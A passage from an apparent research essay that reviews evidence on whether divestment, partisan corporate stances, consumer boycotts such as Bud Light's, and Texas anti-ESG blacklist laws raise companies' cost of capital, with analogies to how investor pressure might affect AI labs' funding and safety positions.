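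Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, doubted that there was a carbon premium, meaning higher returns on the stocks of companies with higher emissions. Because most companies don't publish their emissions, data vendors estimate more than 70% of the figures in the standard American databases. These estimates depend almost entirely on a company's size, sales growth and industry, and the year, so a high estimate mostly means that the company is large and growing. In American data from 2005 to 2019, Aswani and colleagues found the premium with estimated emissions but little sign of it with disclosed emissions.

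The premium also vanished when they used emissions intensity, which is emissions divided by sales. They argued that intensity better measures how clean a company is, because splitting a company in two would halve the total emissions per firm without cutting any pollution. Bolton and Kacperczyk replied that total emissions are the relevant measure of climate policy risk, according to *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance* (2024). They also argued that disclosure reduces investors' uncertainty, which would lower the premium for the companies that disclose.

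The reply may be right about climate policy, but it doesn't support the claim that divestment caused the premium. Bolton and Kacperczyk themselves found that institutions use emissions intensity to decide which dirty companies to avoid. If those institutions were raising the cost of capital, companies with high intensity should earn higher returns, but they don't, except perhaps in Aswani and colleagues' European data. High emitters there earned somewhat more, but the difference disappeared in comparisons within industries, so investors may dislike certain industries as a whole.

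Newer work has made the premium look weaker still. Zhang's *Carbon Returns across the Globe* (2025) points out that investors learn a company's emissions only after a long delay. Emissions rise with sales, and strong sales raise share prices, so comparing emissions with returns from the same year shows high emitters doing well, even though nobody could have used the emissions figures to pick them. When Zhang allowed for the delay, high emitters had lower returns than low emitters in the United States, and there was no significant difference worldwide.

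Oil prices further complicate the evidence. Earlier researchers found that the carbon premium rose after governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in December 2015, and concluded that investors were starting to take climate policy seriously. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Brown Oil Shocks and Carbon Premium*, separated energy companies from other heavy emitters, such as manufacturers, which can pass higher fuel costs on to customers. They attribute most of the rise to the oil crash of 2014 to 2016.

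Even a large and visible cost of climate policy hasn't clearly raised the return investors demand. Heavy industry and power producers in the European Union need permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. According to *The Price of Emissions* (2026), carbon costs reached 12.4% of operating income in 2023 for the most exposed quarter of firms, yet the extra return on their shares was not statistically significant. Investors may well have paid less for these companies because they expected lower profits, which would be a loss for the owners without raising the companies' cost of capital.

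None of this proves that divestment had no effect. The columnist Verdickt reports that companies with low emissions intensity earned significantly more than dirty ones between 2010 and 2025. If investors were dropping dirty companies throughout that period, falling prices would have lowered returns at first, and the higher cost of capital would have raised them only later. But returns would also have been low if the companies did badly. *Why carbon emissions are associated with higher stock returns*, a column from the research network CEPR, criticizes some ESG advocates for reading either result as good news. They conclude that being green pays if green companies do well, and that dirty companies' capital must have become more expensive if dirty companies do well. Returns aren't much use for deciding whether divestment works if either result supports the same conclusion.

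### What companies do when their capital gets more expensive

Even a successful divestment campaign might not change a company in the way investors hope. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that high-emission companies became dirtier when capital became more expensive, while low-emission companies hardly changed when it became cheaper.

The Evidence-Based Investor, a website about investment research, reports that when a dirty company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tonnes per million dollars of sales. Other measures of the cost of capital gave increases of four to five tonnes. Clean companies, such as insurers, have little pollution to cut and showed no significant response in either direction. The average dirty company emitted 257 times as much per dollar of sales as the average clean one.

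A likely reason for this is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, so a company short of money keeps running what it has. Hartzmark and Shue also criticise investors for rewarding percentage cuts in emissions. A company that emits 257 tonnes and cuts 1% saves about five times as much as one that emits a single tonne and halves it, but gets far less credit.

The link between a firm's cost of capital and its emissions may not be causal. A slump in the price of steel can lower a steelmaker's sales in dollars and also frighten its investors. Its emissions per dollar of sales would then rise together with its cost of capital, even if neither affected the other. The size of the harm also depends on how much divestment changes the cost of capital. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that the effect is 0.44 basis points, Hartzmark and Shue's estimate implies less than 0.03 extra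 tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales, which is too small to worry about.

The result matters more if investors can really make capital expensive. Extending it from steel and cement to AI labs is a stretch, but it suggests that financial pressure is better at discouraging caution than encouraging it. Caution often costs a lab money now, through a postponed release or a refused contract, and its benefits come later, if at all, so a lab that runs short of money will be tempted to be less cautious. Investors who dislike a lab's safety positions could therefore get what they want by making its capital expensive, while those who shun a reckless lab might make it more reckless.

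### How the measurements compare with the exclusion formula

The exclusion formula predicts a much smaller effect for sin stocks than Hong and Kacperczyk measured. In Blitz and Fabozzi's data, alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies made up 2.5% of the American market on average. About 12% of professionally managed money went through some kind of social screen in 2001. If the part of the sin portfolio's return unrelated to the market has a volatility of 15% a year, and risk aversion is 3, as in the earlier example, the cost of capital rises by about 2 basis points. The measured 2.5% a year is roughly a hundred times as large. For the formula to produce that figure, the owners of about 94% of all wealth would have to refuse sin stocks.

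Hong and Kacperczyk thought they could reconcile the two with a model in which the investors who refuse sin stocks, mostly big institutions, tolerate over three times as much risk as the individuals left to buy them. They also assumed that lawsuits make sin companies' cash flows twice as volatile as other companies'. Sin stocks then return about 2 percentage points more than other stocks, but most of this comes from the assumed volatility. If 10% of investors refuse sin stocks, the gap is 1.9 points, and if those investors buy them like everyone else, it is still 1.4 points. Exclusion itself adds only half a point, although that is far more than 2 basis points.

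They also cited a model by Petajisto, in which professional fund managers set prices and have to earn back the fees they charge, 1% to 1.5% of assets a year. A manager won't study a neglected stock unless it is cheap enough to pay for the effort. A 10% change in the number of shares that managers must absorb can then move the price by 15%. The model may work well for a small casino company that one analyst follows, but it is a poor description of a listed AI lab worth over a trillion dollars, which every large fund already studies.

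For fossil fuels, the gap between formula and measurement is wider. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives 0.44 basis points, while Bolton and Kacperczyk measured a premium of 2% to 4%, several hundred times larger. In this case, newer studies suggest that the measurement was wrong, and even Bolton and Kacperczyk didn't think exclusion explained most of the premium.

These were mostly mature companies with steady cash flows, which limits what we can learn from them about AI labs. A tobacco company can pay for its factories from cigarette sales. If investors undervalue its shares, it doesn't have to sell any, and it may even gain by buying some back. Each 1% off the share price would cost a lab about $800 million in a sale the size of Anthropic's, and the lab may have to sell again a year or two later.

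Sin companies that needed outside money could borrow it. Hong and Kacperczyk found that debt's share of their financing was about 19% larger than at a typical company, perhaps because outsiders find it harder to trace a company's lenders than its owners. Lenders want earnings that reliably cover the interest, and an AI lab that spends far more than it earns doesn't have them. It can pledge its computers as collateral or ask a rich partner to guarantee the loan, but that brings in another party with its own opinions.

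Tobacco and alcohol companies also had many possible buyers, each of whom needed to take only a small stake. The $1.75 trillion lab described earlier makes up as much of the market as all the alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies in Blitz and Fabozzi's data combined, and its shares would be much more volatile than a portfolio of those companies. If the owners of 12% of wealth refused to buy its shares, the formula gives an increase of about 16 basis points instead of 2. With the growth rates in the earlier example, that would lower the share price by about 3%, or roughly $2.6 billion on an $81 billion sale. An unlisted lab depends on even fewer buyers, and the sin-stock studies cover only listed companies.

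A lab can drop a safety position much more easily than a distiller can stop making spirits, so even a modest penalty from investors might persuade a lab to drop a position it values little. But a lab's caution attracts some investors and repels others, whereas hardly anyone buys tobacco shares because they admire smoking. Nearly all the moral pressure on sin stocks was against them, so the sin-stock figures probably overstate how much a divided public would affect a lab's share price.

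## What happened to companies that took contested political positions

Companies that take sides on a political issue please some people and anger others, so they are a closer comparison for AI labs than cigarette makers are. Over the past decade many American companies have taken sides, often on race, guns, abortion or gay rights. Researchers have mostly judged the consequences by share prices in the days around each announcement.

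### How an event study works

An event study starts from the day the public first learned of the announcement. The researcher uses the company's daily share prices from an earlier period, often most of a year, to estimate how the share usually moves with the market, and then predicts its return on the day of the announcement. The "abnormal return" is the actual return minus the predicted return.

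Suppose a $50 billion company's shares typically move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day it takes a stance on abortion, the market rises 0.5%, so its shares should rise 0.6%, but they fall 0.9%. The abnormal return is −1.5%, which leaves shareholders $750 million poorer than expected.

A single event is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. If this company's price typically moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons, a 1.5% drop is nothing unusual. Averaging over 293 unrelated events would cut that noise to about 0.12%, so even a half-percent drop would stand out. Researchers also add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to digest it. A longer window captures more of the effect, but also more unrelated news.

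The method measures the change in what investors will pay for the shares, whatever the reason. A 1.5% fall may mean that investors expect customers to leave or an angry government to cancel contracts, or that they dislike the stance and want a higher return for holding the shares. Only the last of these would raise the cost of capital. Telling them apart requires looking at what happened to sales, taxes and borrowing costs afterwards, or at whose opinions best predict the price reaction.

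### Average reactions to a political stance

*Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (Bhagwat, Warren and colleagues, 2020) studied 293 times between 2011 and 2016 when one of 149 companies publicly took a side on a partisan issue. Share prices fell on average. But according to Gaines-Ross, in *Corporate Activism*, they rose by 0.71% when a stance fitted the views of the company's customers, employees and lawmakers, and fell by 2.45% when it clashed with them. In slides, Warren (2023) put 29% of the events in the first group and 12.3% in the second. Annual sales grew by 12% in the first group and fell by 4.3% in the second.

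Investors seem to have reacted mostly to how they expected a stance to affect business. They treated it as a sign that managers were spending resources on something other than profit, with uncertain results. The University of Oregon's *Study shows corporate activism can help, or hurt, the bottom line* adds that share prices didn't move if the stance suited customers and one of the other two groups, if the company explained why the stance was good for business, or if it took the stance together with other companies. A lab that backs a safety bill alongside its rivals would presumably lose less than one that backs it alone.

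Other studies have found that share prices rose after activism by companies and chief executives. *Partisan Corporate Speech* (Cassidy and Kempf, 2025) cites two recent ones, by Mkrtchyan and colleagues and by Homroy and Gangopadhyay. Cassidy and Kempf think findings conflict partly because most researchers collect their cases from news coverage, which favours stances that caused controversy.

To avoid this, Cassidy and Kempf took 4.4 million tweets by S&P 500 companies and used tweets by members of Congress to identify phrases that sound Democratic or Republican. This left 8,990 strongly partisan tweets, counting only each company's first on each topic. The share price hardly moved on the day of the tweet. From that day to the tenth trading day after it, the price fell 0.21% more than market movements explained, or 0.30% more if the tweet was out of character for the company. This slow drop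 is odd because traders can read a tweet within seconds, although Cassidy and Kempf point out that share prices also react slowly to new laws. Only about 7% of the partisan tweets contained a concrete action, such as a donation or a measurable target, so the result is weak evidence about how investors would treat a company that turns down a contract on principle.

Investors' politics also mattered. Cassidy and Kempf used the fraction of a company's shares held by sustainability funds as a rough measure of how left-leaning its owners were. After surprising tweets, returns over the same period were about 0.24% higher when the tweet matched the owners' politics one standard deviation better. A better match with employees' politics was associated with higher returns only in the first few days. This is the most direct evidence that investors' tastes affect share prices, but it isn't conclusive,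 because companies that attract sustainability funds may also have left-leaning customers.

Investors may even have caused some of the tweets. After Larry Fink of BlackRock urged chief executives in January 2019 to lead on divisive social and political issues, companies in which BlackRock held a lot of shares shifted towards Democratic language more than others did. The difference between the quarter of companies with the highest BlackRock ownership and the quarter with the lowest was small, about half a percentage point of all their tweets.

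Cassidy and Kempf use a model to explain why companies would please investors by doing something that lowers the share price. In the model, every investor is a Democrat or a Republican, and neither group is rich enough to own the whole company. Suppose a share will pay out $100, and investors value it more if the company takes their side and less if it takes the other, by $3 for Democrats and $2 for Republicans. If the company sides with the Democrats, they would pay up to $103, but Republicans would pay only $98. The company needs money from both groups, so the price for everyone is $98. If it sides with the Republicans, the price is $97. A company that has to choose will side with the Democrats because opposing them would lower the price more, but its share price will still fall.

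The model leaves out investors who don't care about politics. If those investors and the Democrats together could buy all the shares, the price would stay at $100 despite Republican displeasure. As in Merton's formula, the penalty depends on the company's size relative to the wealth of the investors willing to own it. Most companies don't need to worry about that, but a lab that wants to sell $81 billion of shares might.

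The effects of criticism also seem to last longer than those of praise. *The double-edged sword* (2026) covers 159 listed brands that took positions on the 2022 crisis in Ukraine and more than 41,000 user posts about them. Praise lifted a company's shares briefly, while criticism was associated with a lasting decline. Some critics may have targeted companies that were already in trouble.

### Bud Light

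In April 2023 Bud Light, then the best-selling beer in the United States, sent the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney cans with her face on them, and she posted about it on Instagram. Conservatives called for a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) tracked the purchases of 150,000 households and found that sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. The drop was 32% in mostly Republican counties and 22% in mostly Democratic ones. By the end of the year sales were down 32% overall, probably because shops had given the beer less shelf space, which reduced sales everywhere.

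Boycotts and the campaigns that oppose them rarely last as long as the Bud Light boycott did. When the head of Goya Foods praised Trump in 2020, sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) reports that the increase had disappeared after three weeks. Liaukonyte and colleagues think Bud Light was unusually easy to boycott because similar beers stood next to it on the shelf. Businesses that buy AI models can often switch too, although rewriting software for a different model takes more effort than buying a different beer.

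The shares of AB InBev, the Belgian company that owns the brand, fell by about 11% in the weeks after the post, Good Morning America reported. MASB, a marketing industry body, did a simple event study that compared the shares with the Dow Jones index over the first month. The shares fell by 3.1% while the index rose by 2.3%, so the company lost $4.3 billion in market value, or $7.5 billion relative to the index. The second figure assumes that a Belgian brewer would otherwise have kept pace with 30 large American companies.

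Lost beer sales can explain most of the 11% fall in the company's value, which was about $15 billion. MASB's *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4* reports that the company's North American gross profit fell by $1.2 billion in 2023. That is roughly $0.9 billion after tax, and losing that much every year forever would cost shareholders about $11 billion at a required return of 8%. The comparison is rough, because investors didn't yet know the full-year figures and the boycott may not have caused the whole loss. But it suggests that investors' own distaste explains little of the fall.

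AB InBev recovered from the backlash, but Bud Light's sales have kept falling. The company's US revenue fell by 9.5% in 2023, but Value the Markets' *Beer maker Anheuser-Busch InBev sees operating profits rise for 2023 despite backlash* reports that group-wide operating profit rose by 7%. By August 2026 the company's market value was $38 billion higher than after the backlash, according to Beer Marketer's Insights' *Bud Light Measured Media Down 14% to $44 Mil vs Mich Ultra* (2026). Its Michelob Ultra is now the top-selling American beer. *AB InBev shifts Bud Light marketing as U.S. sales decline continues* (Ryan, 2026) cites an analyst who expects Bud Light to sell 12.7 million barrels this year, compared with 15.8 million in 2024 and 41 million at its peak in 2007 and 2008.

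The long decline supports Mittal (2023), who argued that mediocre beer and bad management had weakened the brand for years and that the post was only a trigger. Those weaknesses may explain why drinkers didn't come back, but not why so many left within three months.

### Disney and Delta

Disney's main opponent was Florida's state government. In March 2022, under pressure from employees, Disney's chief executive publicly opposed a state law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Within weeks Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law to abolish the special district through which Disney ran roads, building permits and other local services around Walt Disney World. In 2023 the state kept the district but let the governor appoint its board. Disney sued and cancelled a planned Florida office campus that would have cost nearly $1 billion. It settled in 2024, then reached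 a development agreement with the new board and planned to invest up to $17 billion in the resort.

Disney's shares fell by 44% in 2022, more than twice as much as the S&P 500, but the company's dispute with Florida can explain little of this. Disney's streaming business lost about $4 billion that fiscal year. Visitors were returning after the pandemic, and revenue from parks and merchandise rose by more than 70%, so any customer boycott was too small to notice. The dispute's clearest effect on credit was on the district's debt of about $1 billion. The rating agency Fitch warned in April 2022 that it might downgrade this debt, because nobody knew who would repay it if the state dissolved the district.

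After Delta Air Lines ended a discount for National Rifle Association members in 2018, Georgia lawmakers retaliated by withdrawing a tax break worth an estimated $40 million, according to TCU Magazine's *High-stakes Stances*. The tax break was worth about 1% of Delta's profit that year. Even if investors had expected Delta to lose that amount every year, the loss would have been less than the 2.45% that Bhagwat and colleagues found for badly matched stances.

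### Target

Target has faced boycotts from both sides. In May 2023 conservatives objected to its Pride Month merchandise, some customers threatened staff, and the company withdrew some of the products. Comparable sales, which leave out the effect of opening new stores, fell 5.4% in the following quarter. Management named the reaction to the Pride range as one cause, but shoppers were also spending less on clothes and household goods generally.

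In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, Target ended several of its diversity programmes. Black church leaders and others organised a boycott, and comparable sales fell by 3.8% in the next quarter. The share price dropped by about a third between late January and late May. Tariffs on imports and weak demand for the things Target sells explain some of this. World Finance's *2026* (2026) lists both Target and Walmart among the one in eight companies that have weakened their diversity policies, yet Walmart's comparable US sales rose by 4.5% in the same quarter. Walmart sells more groceries, which people keep buying when money is short. But Target had advertised its diversity policies for years, and probably had more customers who cared about them.

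Customers did most of the political damage in both episodes, and investors then sued over it. In February 2025 the Florida state body that manages public pension money sued Target, alleging that the company had misled shareholders about the risks of its diversity and Pride campaigns. The suit claimed that customers' anger had lowered the value of Target's shares, which isn't evidence that investors with no political motive would have charged Target more for capital.

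Companies with a well-known position can be hurt by keeping it or by dropping it. An AI lab that gave up a usage limit to please the government might lose customers and researchers who had chosen it because of that limit.

### Do Republicans and Democrats invest differently?

In principle, partisan investors could abandon a company, as Bud Light's customers did. *Political Polarization and Finance* (Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2024) reviews the research and finds a large and often growing partisan gap in the financial decisions of households, executives and financial firms. A study of wealthy households by Pan, Pikulina, Siegel and Wang, described in the Foster School of Business' *New Research*, found that the stock portfolios of Republican and Democratic investors differed very little in the early 2000s, but by 2019 about 20% of their value was invested differently. Republicans favored ExxonMobil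 and Johnson & Johnson, while Democrats favored Microsoft and Amazon.

Some of this gap reflects where people live, since Texans may like oil stocks whatever their politics. To test whether politics also matters, Pan and colleagues studied what happened when Sinclair, a conservative television network, expanded into new local markets. Its arrival moved counties to the right, and their portfolios then diverged from those of other counties. Politics therefore seems to cause part of the gap, though four-fifths of the portfolios still overlap.

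Professional investors also favor companies whose executives share their politics. Kiplinger's *Is Your Mutual Fund Politically Biased?* reports that partisan fund managers put about 43% of their assets into such companies, and that their clients earn less as a result. The figure is hard to interpret on its own, because most executives with a party are Republicans, so a Republican who picked stocks at random would own many of their firms. But Lamont's *The polarized market hypothesis* also reports that managers hold more than the normal amount of stock in companies whose chief executive shares their party. Vorsatz (2022) found that institutional investors rule out fund managers whose politics differ from their own, and that Republican managers with Democratic-leaning clients lost money to withdrawals during the Covid crisis.

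Lamont isn't sure what this does to prices. Opposing tastes may cancel out, or a stock with more haters than admirers may fall. But the price might also rise if the most optimistic buyers have enough money to set it. In Cassidy and Kempf's model, the least friendly investors set the price instead, and the two arguments differ mainly over how rich the admirers are.

### Loans and new shares

The evidence on how a political stance affects a company's cost of capital is limited and mostly indirect. None of these activism studies measured the effect on the interest rate a company pays or the price at which it sells new shares.

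The share price drops at least put an upper limit on the rise in a company's cost of capital. This estimate assumes that investors' distaste caused each entire drop, and that investors require a 10% annual return from a company whose payouts to shareholders grow 5% a year. Cassidy and Kempf's 0.21% drop then equals a rise of about one basis point in the required return, and the 2.45% drop for badly matched stances equals about 13. In a share sale as large as Anthropic's, a company would raise about $170 million less in the first case and $2 billion less in the second. Lost business explains much of the drop, so the true rise is probably smaller.

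Timing matters more for a share sale than for the cost of capital in general. If the share price dips for a month and recovers, a lab that had to sell shares during that month permanently loses the difference.

AB InBev's lenders seem to have barely reacted to the Bud Light boycott. In September 2023, when the beer's sales were still far below normal, the credit rating agency DBRS Morningstar (2023) took the boycott into account but expected profit margins to recover, and rated the company A (low) with a stable outlook. S&P, another agency, later raised its outlook to positive because the company had been paying down its debt (*Anheuser-Busch InBev outlook revised to positive by S&P on strong cash flow*). AB InBev (2026) told shareholders that it had issued €3.2 billion of bonds in 2025 without raising the average interest rate on its debt. But the company brings in about $11 billion of spare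 cash a year from hundreds of brands, so lenders had little reason to worry about one of them. Most AI labs don't have such a large and varied source of cash.

Bankers charge higher interest when the president belongs to the other party, according to research cited in Khawar's *Partisanship in Fund Portfolios*. An opposing president makes them gloomier about the economy as a whole, so the higher rates don't mean that they punish particular borrowers for their opinions. *Politics and Finance* (Akey, Gupta and Lewellen, 2025) reports that American companies with political connections pay less for bank loans, but not for loans they raise in public markets. Perhaps a banker who knows a company well gives more weight to its connections. A lab that quarrels with the government might lose that discount, but could avoid part of the cost by borrowing in public markets instead.

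Akey and colleagues also report that shares in companies more exposed to sudden changes in government policy earn higher returns. Investors apparently want to be compensated for that risk. If a safety position makes a lab a likely target for officials, its cost of capital could therefore rise even if all its investors agree with the position.

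## State blacklists of financial firms and what they cost

In 2021, Texas became the first state to pass anti-ESG laws aimed at financial firms. Senate Bill 13 protects fossil-fuel companies, and Senate Bill 19 protects the firearms industry. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023), the main study of what the two laws cost, reports that some legislators described Senate Bill 13 as "boycott Texas, and we'll boycott you".

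State funds may sell a blacklisted company's shares and bonds, which could raise the company's cost of capital, or the state may stop hiring the company, which only reduces its revenue. When newspapers report that a state has "divested from" BlackRock, they usually mean that the state moved its money to another manager, not that it sold BlackRock's shares or bonds.

### How Senate Bill 13 works

Under the bill the Texas Legislature enacted, a company boycotts energy companies if it refuses to deal with a fossil-fuel business, stops dealing with it, or does anything else meant to penalise it, harm it economically or limit commercial relations with it. The reason has to be that the business works in fossil fuels and hasn't pledged to go beyond what environmental law requires, or that it trades with such a business. Actions with an "ordinary business purpose" don't count. A bank can therefore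 turn down a coal mine because it expects coal prices to fall, but turning it down for having no emissions target may count as a boycott. The bill doesn't define an ordinary business purpose, so a bank that considers mines without emissions targets bad credit risks can't be sure whether rejecting them is a boycott.

The comptroller, the state's elected chief financial officer, decides which publicly traded financial companies fit the definition and publishes a list of them. He can use public information, including research by nonprofit groups, and he can ask a company to confirm in writing that it doesn't boycott. A company that doesn't confirm this within 60 days is presumed by law to be boycotting. If a company does confirm it, the comptroller can accept the answer without checking it, but he doesn't have to. The news site Deceleration reports that Glenn Hegar, then comptroller, wrote to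 companies asking whether their environmental policies went beyond state and federal requirements, and told them to name any funds they ran that limited fossil-fuel investments.

Hegar published the first list in August 2022. It named BlackRock, nine European companies including UBS and BNP Paribas, and 348 investment funds (Rajgopal, Srivastava and Zhao, 2023, *Do Political Anti-ESG Sanctions Have Any Economic Substance?*).

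Six state funds must act on the list. Five are pension systems, and the sixth is the Permanent School Fund, an endowment that helps pay for public schools. Each fund must tell the comptroller within 30 days which listed companies it has invested in, and warn those companies in writing. A company then has 90 days to stop boycotting. If it does, the comptroller must take it off the list. Otherwise the fund must sell at least half of the company's securities within 180 days of the warning and all of them within 360, and may not buy more.

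The bill's exceptions are broad. A fund can ignore any requirement it considers inconsistent with its duty to the people whose money it invests. It can stop selling if it has clear and convincing evidence that the sales would lose money or make its portfolio stray from its benchmark index. It can also stay in mutual funds and private equity funds that hold a blacklisted company, as long as it writes to their managers to ask for a version without that company. But the bill bars pensioners from suing over any of these decisions, and anyone who tries must pay the other side's legal costs.

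A separate part of the bill applies to government contracts well beyond finance. Any company with ten or more full-time employees that wants a publicly funded contract worth $100,000 or more must confirm in writing that it doesn't boycott energy companies and won't do so during the contract. The state, cities and school districts must include this clause unless it conflicts with their legal duties in issuing debt or investing money. Senate Bill 19 forbids state and local governments from contracting with lenders that limit their business with the firearms industry.

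The firearms law seems to have mattered more to the big American banks. After mass shootings in Las Vegas and at a school in Parkland, Florida, Citigroup had stopped lending to shops that sold guns to people under 21 or without background checks. Bank of America, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs adopted similar policies. All four banks stopped arranging bond sales for Texas governments on 1 September 2021, the day both laws took effect, though none was on the comptroller's 2022 energy list.

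### What other states withdrew

Legislators elsewhere followed quickly. Sun, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-ESG Policy Spillovers*, counted 182 anti-ESG bills in 36 states between 2021 and 2023. Thirty of these, in 16 states, became laws that directly restrict how public pension funds invest. Many of the bills did little more than require funds to consider only financial returns, which fund managers say they already do. *The ESG Backlash and the Demand for ESG Mutual Funds* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of the bills probably have little or no effect on ESG investing.

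Officials in a few states withdrew public money from BlackRock. In January 2022, West Virginia's treasurer stopped using a BlackRock fund that held about $20 million of the state's cash. Later that year, the treasurer barred BlackRock and four other financial institutions from state banking contracts over their policies on coal. Florida pulled $2 billion from BlackRock in December 2022. The largest withdrawal came in March 2024, when the Texas Permanent School Fund ended a contract under which BlackRock managed about $8.5 billion.

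BlackRock managed about $10 trillion at the time, so the three withdrawals together were roughly 0.1% of the assets it managed. If it charged the school fund 0.1% a year, a high fee for simple index investments, losing the contract cost it $8.5 million of its nearly $18 billion in annual revenue.

Other public funds refused to divest. Kentucky's treasurer published a list of eleven financial firms in January 2023, but the pension system for the state's county employees declined to sell, citing its duty to its members. In Oklahoma, the board of the Public Employees Retirement System used an exemption to keep BlackRock and State Street after estimating that replacing them would cost about $10 million. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed that nothing had changed for some funds in states whose officials took a strong stance. It also reported pension funds' estimates of what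 anti-ESG provisions would cost them: $3.6 billion in Kansas, $6.7 billion in Indiana, and $6 billion over ten years in Texas. The funds had an interest in high estimates because they were trying to keep their freedom to invest.

Texas removed BlackRock from its blacklist in June 2025. *From Boardrooms to Courtrooms*, an article on whether anti-ESG laws are constitutional, reports that the state did so only after the company had left two climate organisations. Texas and ten other states were also suing BlackRock over its holdings in coal companies, so the blacklist may not be why it left those organisations.

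### The lawsuits

The American Sustainable Business Council, which represents more than 200,000 businesses, sued Texas officials in 2024 over Senate Bill 13. Two of its members, the small investment firms Etho Capital and Sphere, ran funds on the comptroller's list. In February 2026, Judge Alan Albright of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas declared the law unconstitutional and barred the state from enforcing it (*American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*).

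Albright first found that the law was overbroad under the First Amendment, meaning that it punished a substantial amount of protected speech along with conduct a state may regulate. Texas argued that the law regulated only commercial conduct. But its definition of a boycott includes "any action" meant to penalise a fossil-fuel company, and Albright thought this plainly covered speaking about the dangers of fossil fuels or joining groups that oppose them. Etho had taken part in a climate strike in 2019, and Sphere had joined an online march "to Retire Big Oil".

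Albright also found the law too vague under the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires that an ordinary person be able to tell what a law forbids. A company that "limits commercial relations" with oil producers might be one that drops existing clients or one that only declines new ones. The comptroller had listed companies that said their decisions had ordinary business purposes, without explaining why he didn't believe them. He had also said publicly that companies could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing. Albright found it hard to imagine any conduct that served no ordinary business purpose and yet was not protected expression. If he is right, the definition covers almost nothing that a state may lawfully punish, and any law that copied its wording for use against AI companies would have the same problem.

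Texas appealed. Albright refused to suspend his ruling during the appeal, but on 29 May 2026 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended it in a single sentence without giving reasons. Two of the three judges were Democratic appointees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026). The third, James Ho, explained his vote in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026). He wrote that the law "is about spending, not speech", and that officials are "allowed to boycott those who boycott others". In his view, companies remain free to criticise oil producers, and an investment decision expresses nothing unless somebody explains it. He compared the law to federal rules that withhold public money from universities that discriminate, and noted that another appeals court had upheld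 an Arkansas law against boycotts of Israel.

The disagreement is partly about which part of the law matters most. Ho's argument fits a bank that refuses loans to drillers, but it fits much less well if the comptroller lists an investment firm for belonging to certain associations, since joining an association is not an investment decision. The panel's order doesn't settle this. By June, Texas was enforcing the law again (Pierog 2026, *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action*), and it can continue until the court decides the appeal. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock* shows the business council's written argument as due on 2 July 2026 and records no decision on the appeal.

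Oklahoma's Energy Discrimination Elimination Act of 2022, which contained nearly the same definition of a boycott, has fared worse in court. A state retiree sued, and in July 2024 a county judge permanently barred the state from enforcing the law, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks*. The state's attorney general appealed. Duckworth, Huber and Pierce (2026) point out in *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* that the judge relied on Oklahoma's own constitution, so the decision has little weight elsewhere.

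### What the Texas laws cost borrowers

A city usually pays for a school or a water main by selling municipal bonds through an underwriter, a bank that buys the whole issue and resells it to investors. In a competitive sale, underwriters submit sealed bids and the one offering the lowest interest cost wins. In a negotiated sale, the city picks an underwriter early and agrees on the terms with it. The contract clauses of the two Texas laws apply to underwriters, so each underwriter had to file a letter with the attorney general's office to show that it complied.

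Bank of America, Citigroup, Fidelity Capital Markets, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had underwritten about 35% of Texas's municipal debt by value, but in September 2021 their share fell to zero. Garrett, of the Wharton business school, and Ivanov, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used this sudden exit to measure how the state's blacklist laws affected borrowing costs.

Garrett and Ivanov compared borrowers within Texas, because interest rates everywhere were beginning to rise in late 2021 and comparing Texas yields before and after the laws would have been misleading. Cities and school districts tend to keep using the same underwriters, so the laws should have most affected those that had relied on the five banks. Between 2007 and 2016, the banks handled about 70% of the borrowing of the school district in Pflugerville, near Austin, but none of the borrowing of the one in Mesquite, near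 Dallas. If the laws raised costs, Pflugerville's yields should have risen more than Mesquite's after September 2021. The gap between reliant and non-reliant borrowers had been stable for more than four years before then, which suggests that it would have stayed stable without the laws.

This comparison would still be misleading if large borrowers, who used the five banks most, had a bad year nationwide. So Garrett and Ivanov measured how the same gap changed in other states and subtracted that change. As a further check, they gave more weight to Texas borrowers that resembled one another in size, maturity and type of bond. The table gives the increase in yields, in basis points, under each method.

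| Comparison | Borrowers with one standard deviation more reliance on the five banks | Borrowers that had used the five banks for over half their debt |
|---|---|---|
| Within Texas | 8.3 | 38 |
| Within Texas, less the change in other states | 10.7 | 41 |
| Within Texas, weighted towards similar borrowers | not estimated | 27 |

A standard deviation is about a fifth of a borrower's past debt. The average yield at the time was 2%, so an extra 38 basis points raised the most reliant borrowers' interest bills by nearly a fifth. A school district among them that borrowed $100 million would have paid $380,000 more each year.

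Where borrowers had relied more on the five banks, fewer underwriters bid at auctions after September 2021, the bids were further apart, and the winning yield was higher. Borrowers responded by negotiating more of their sales. Garrett and Ivanov calculated that the switch to negotiation and the change in underwriters explained at most 17% of the rise in yields. They think most of the rest came from weaker competition, which let the remaining underwriters charge more.

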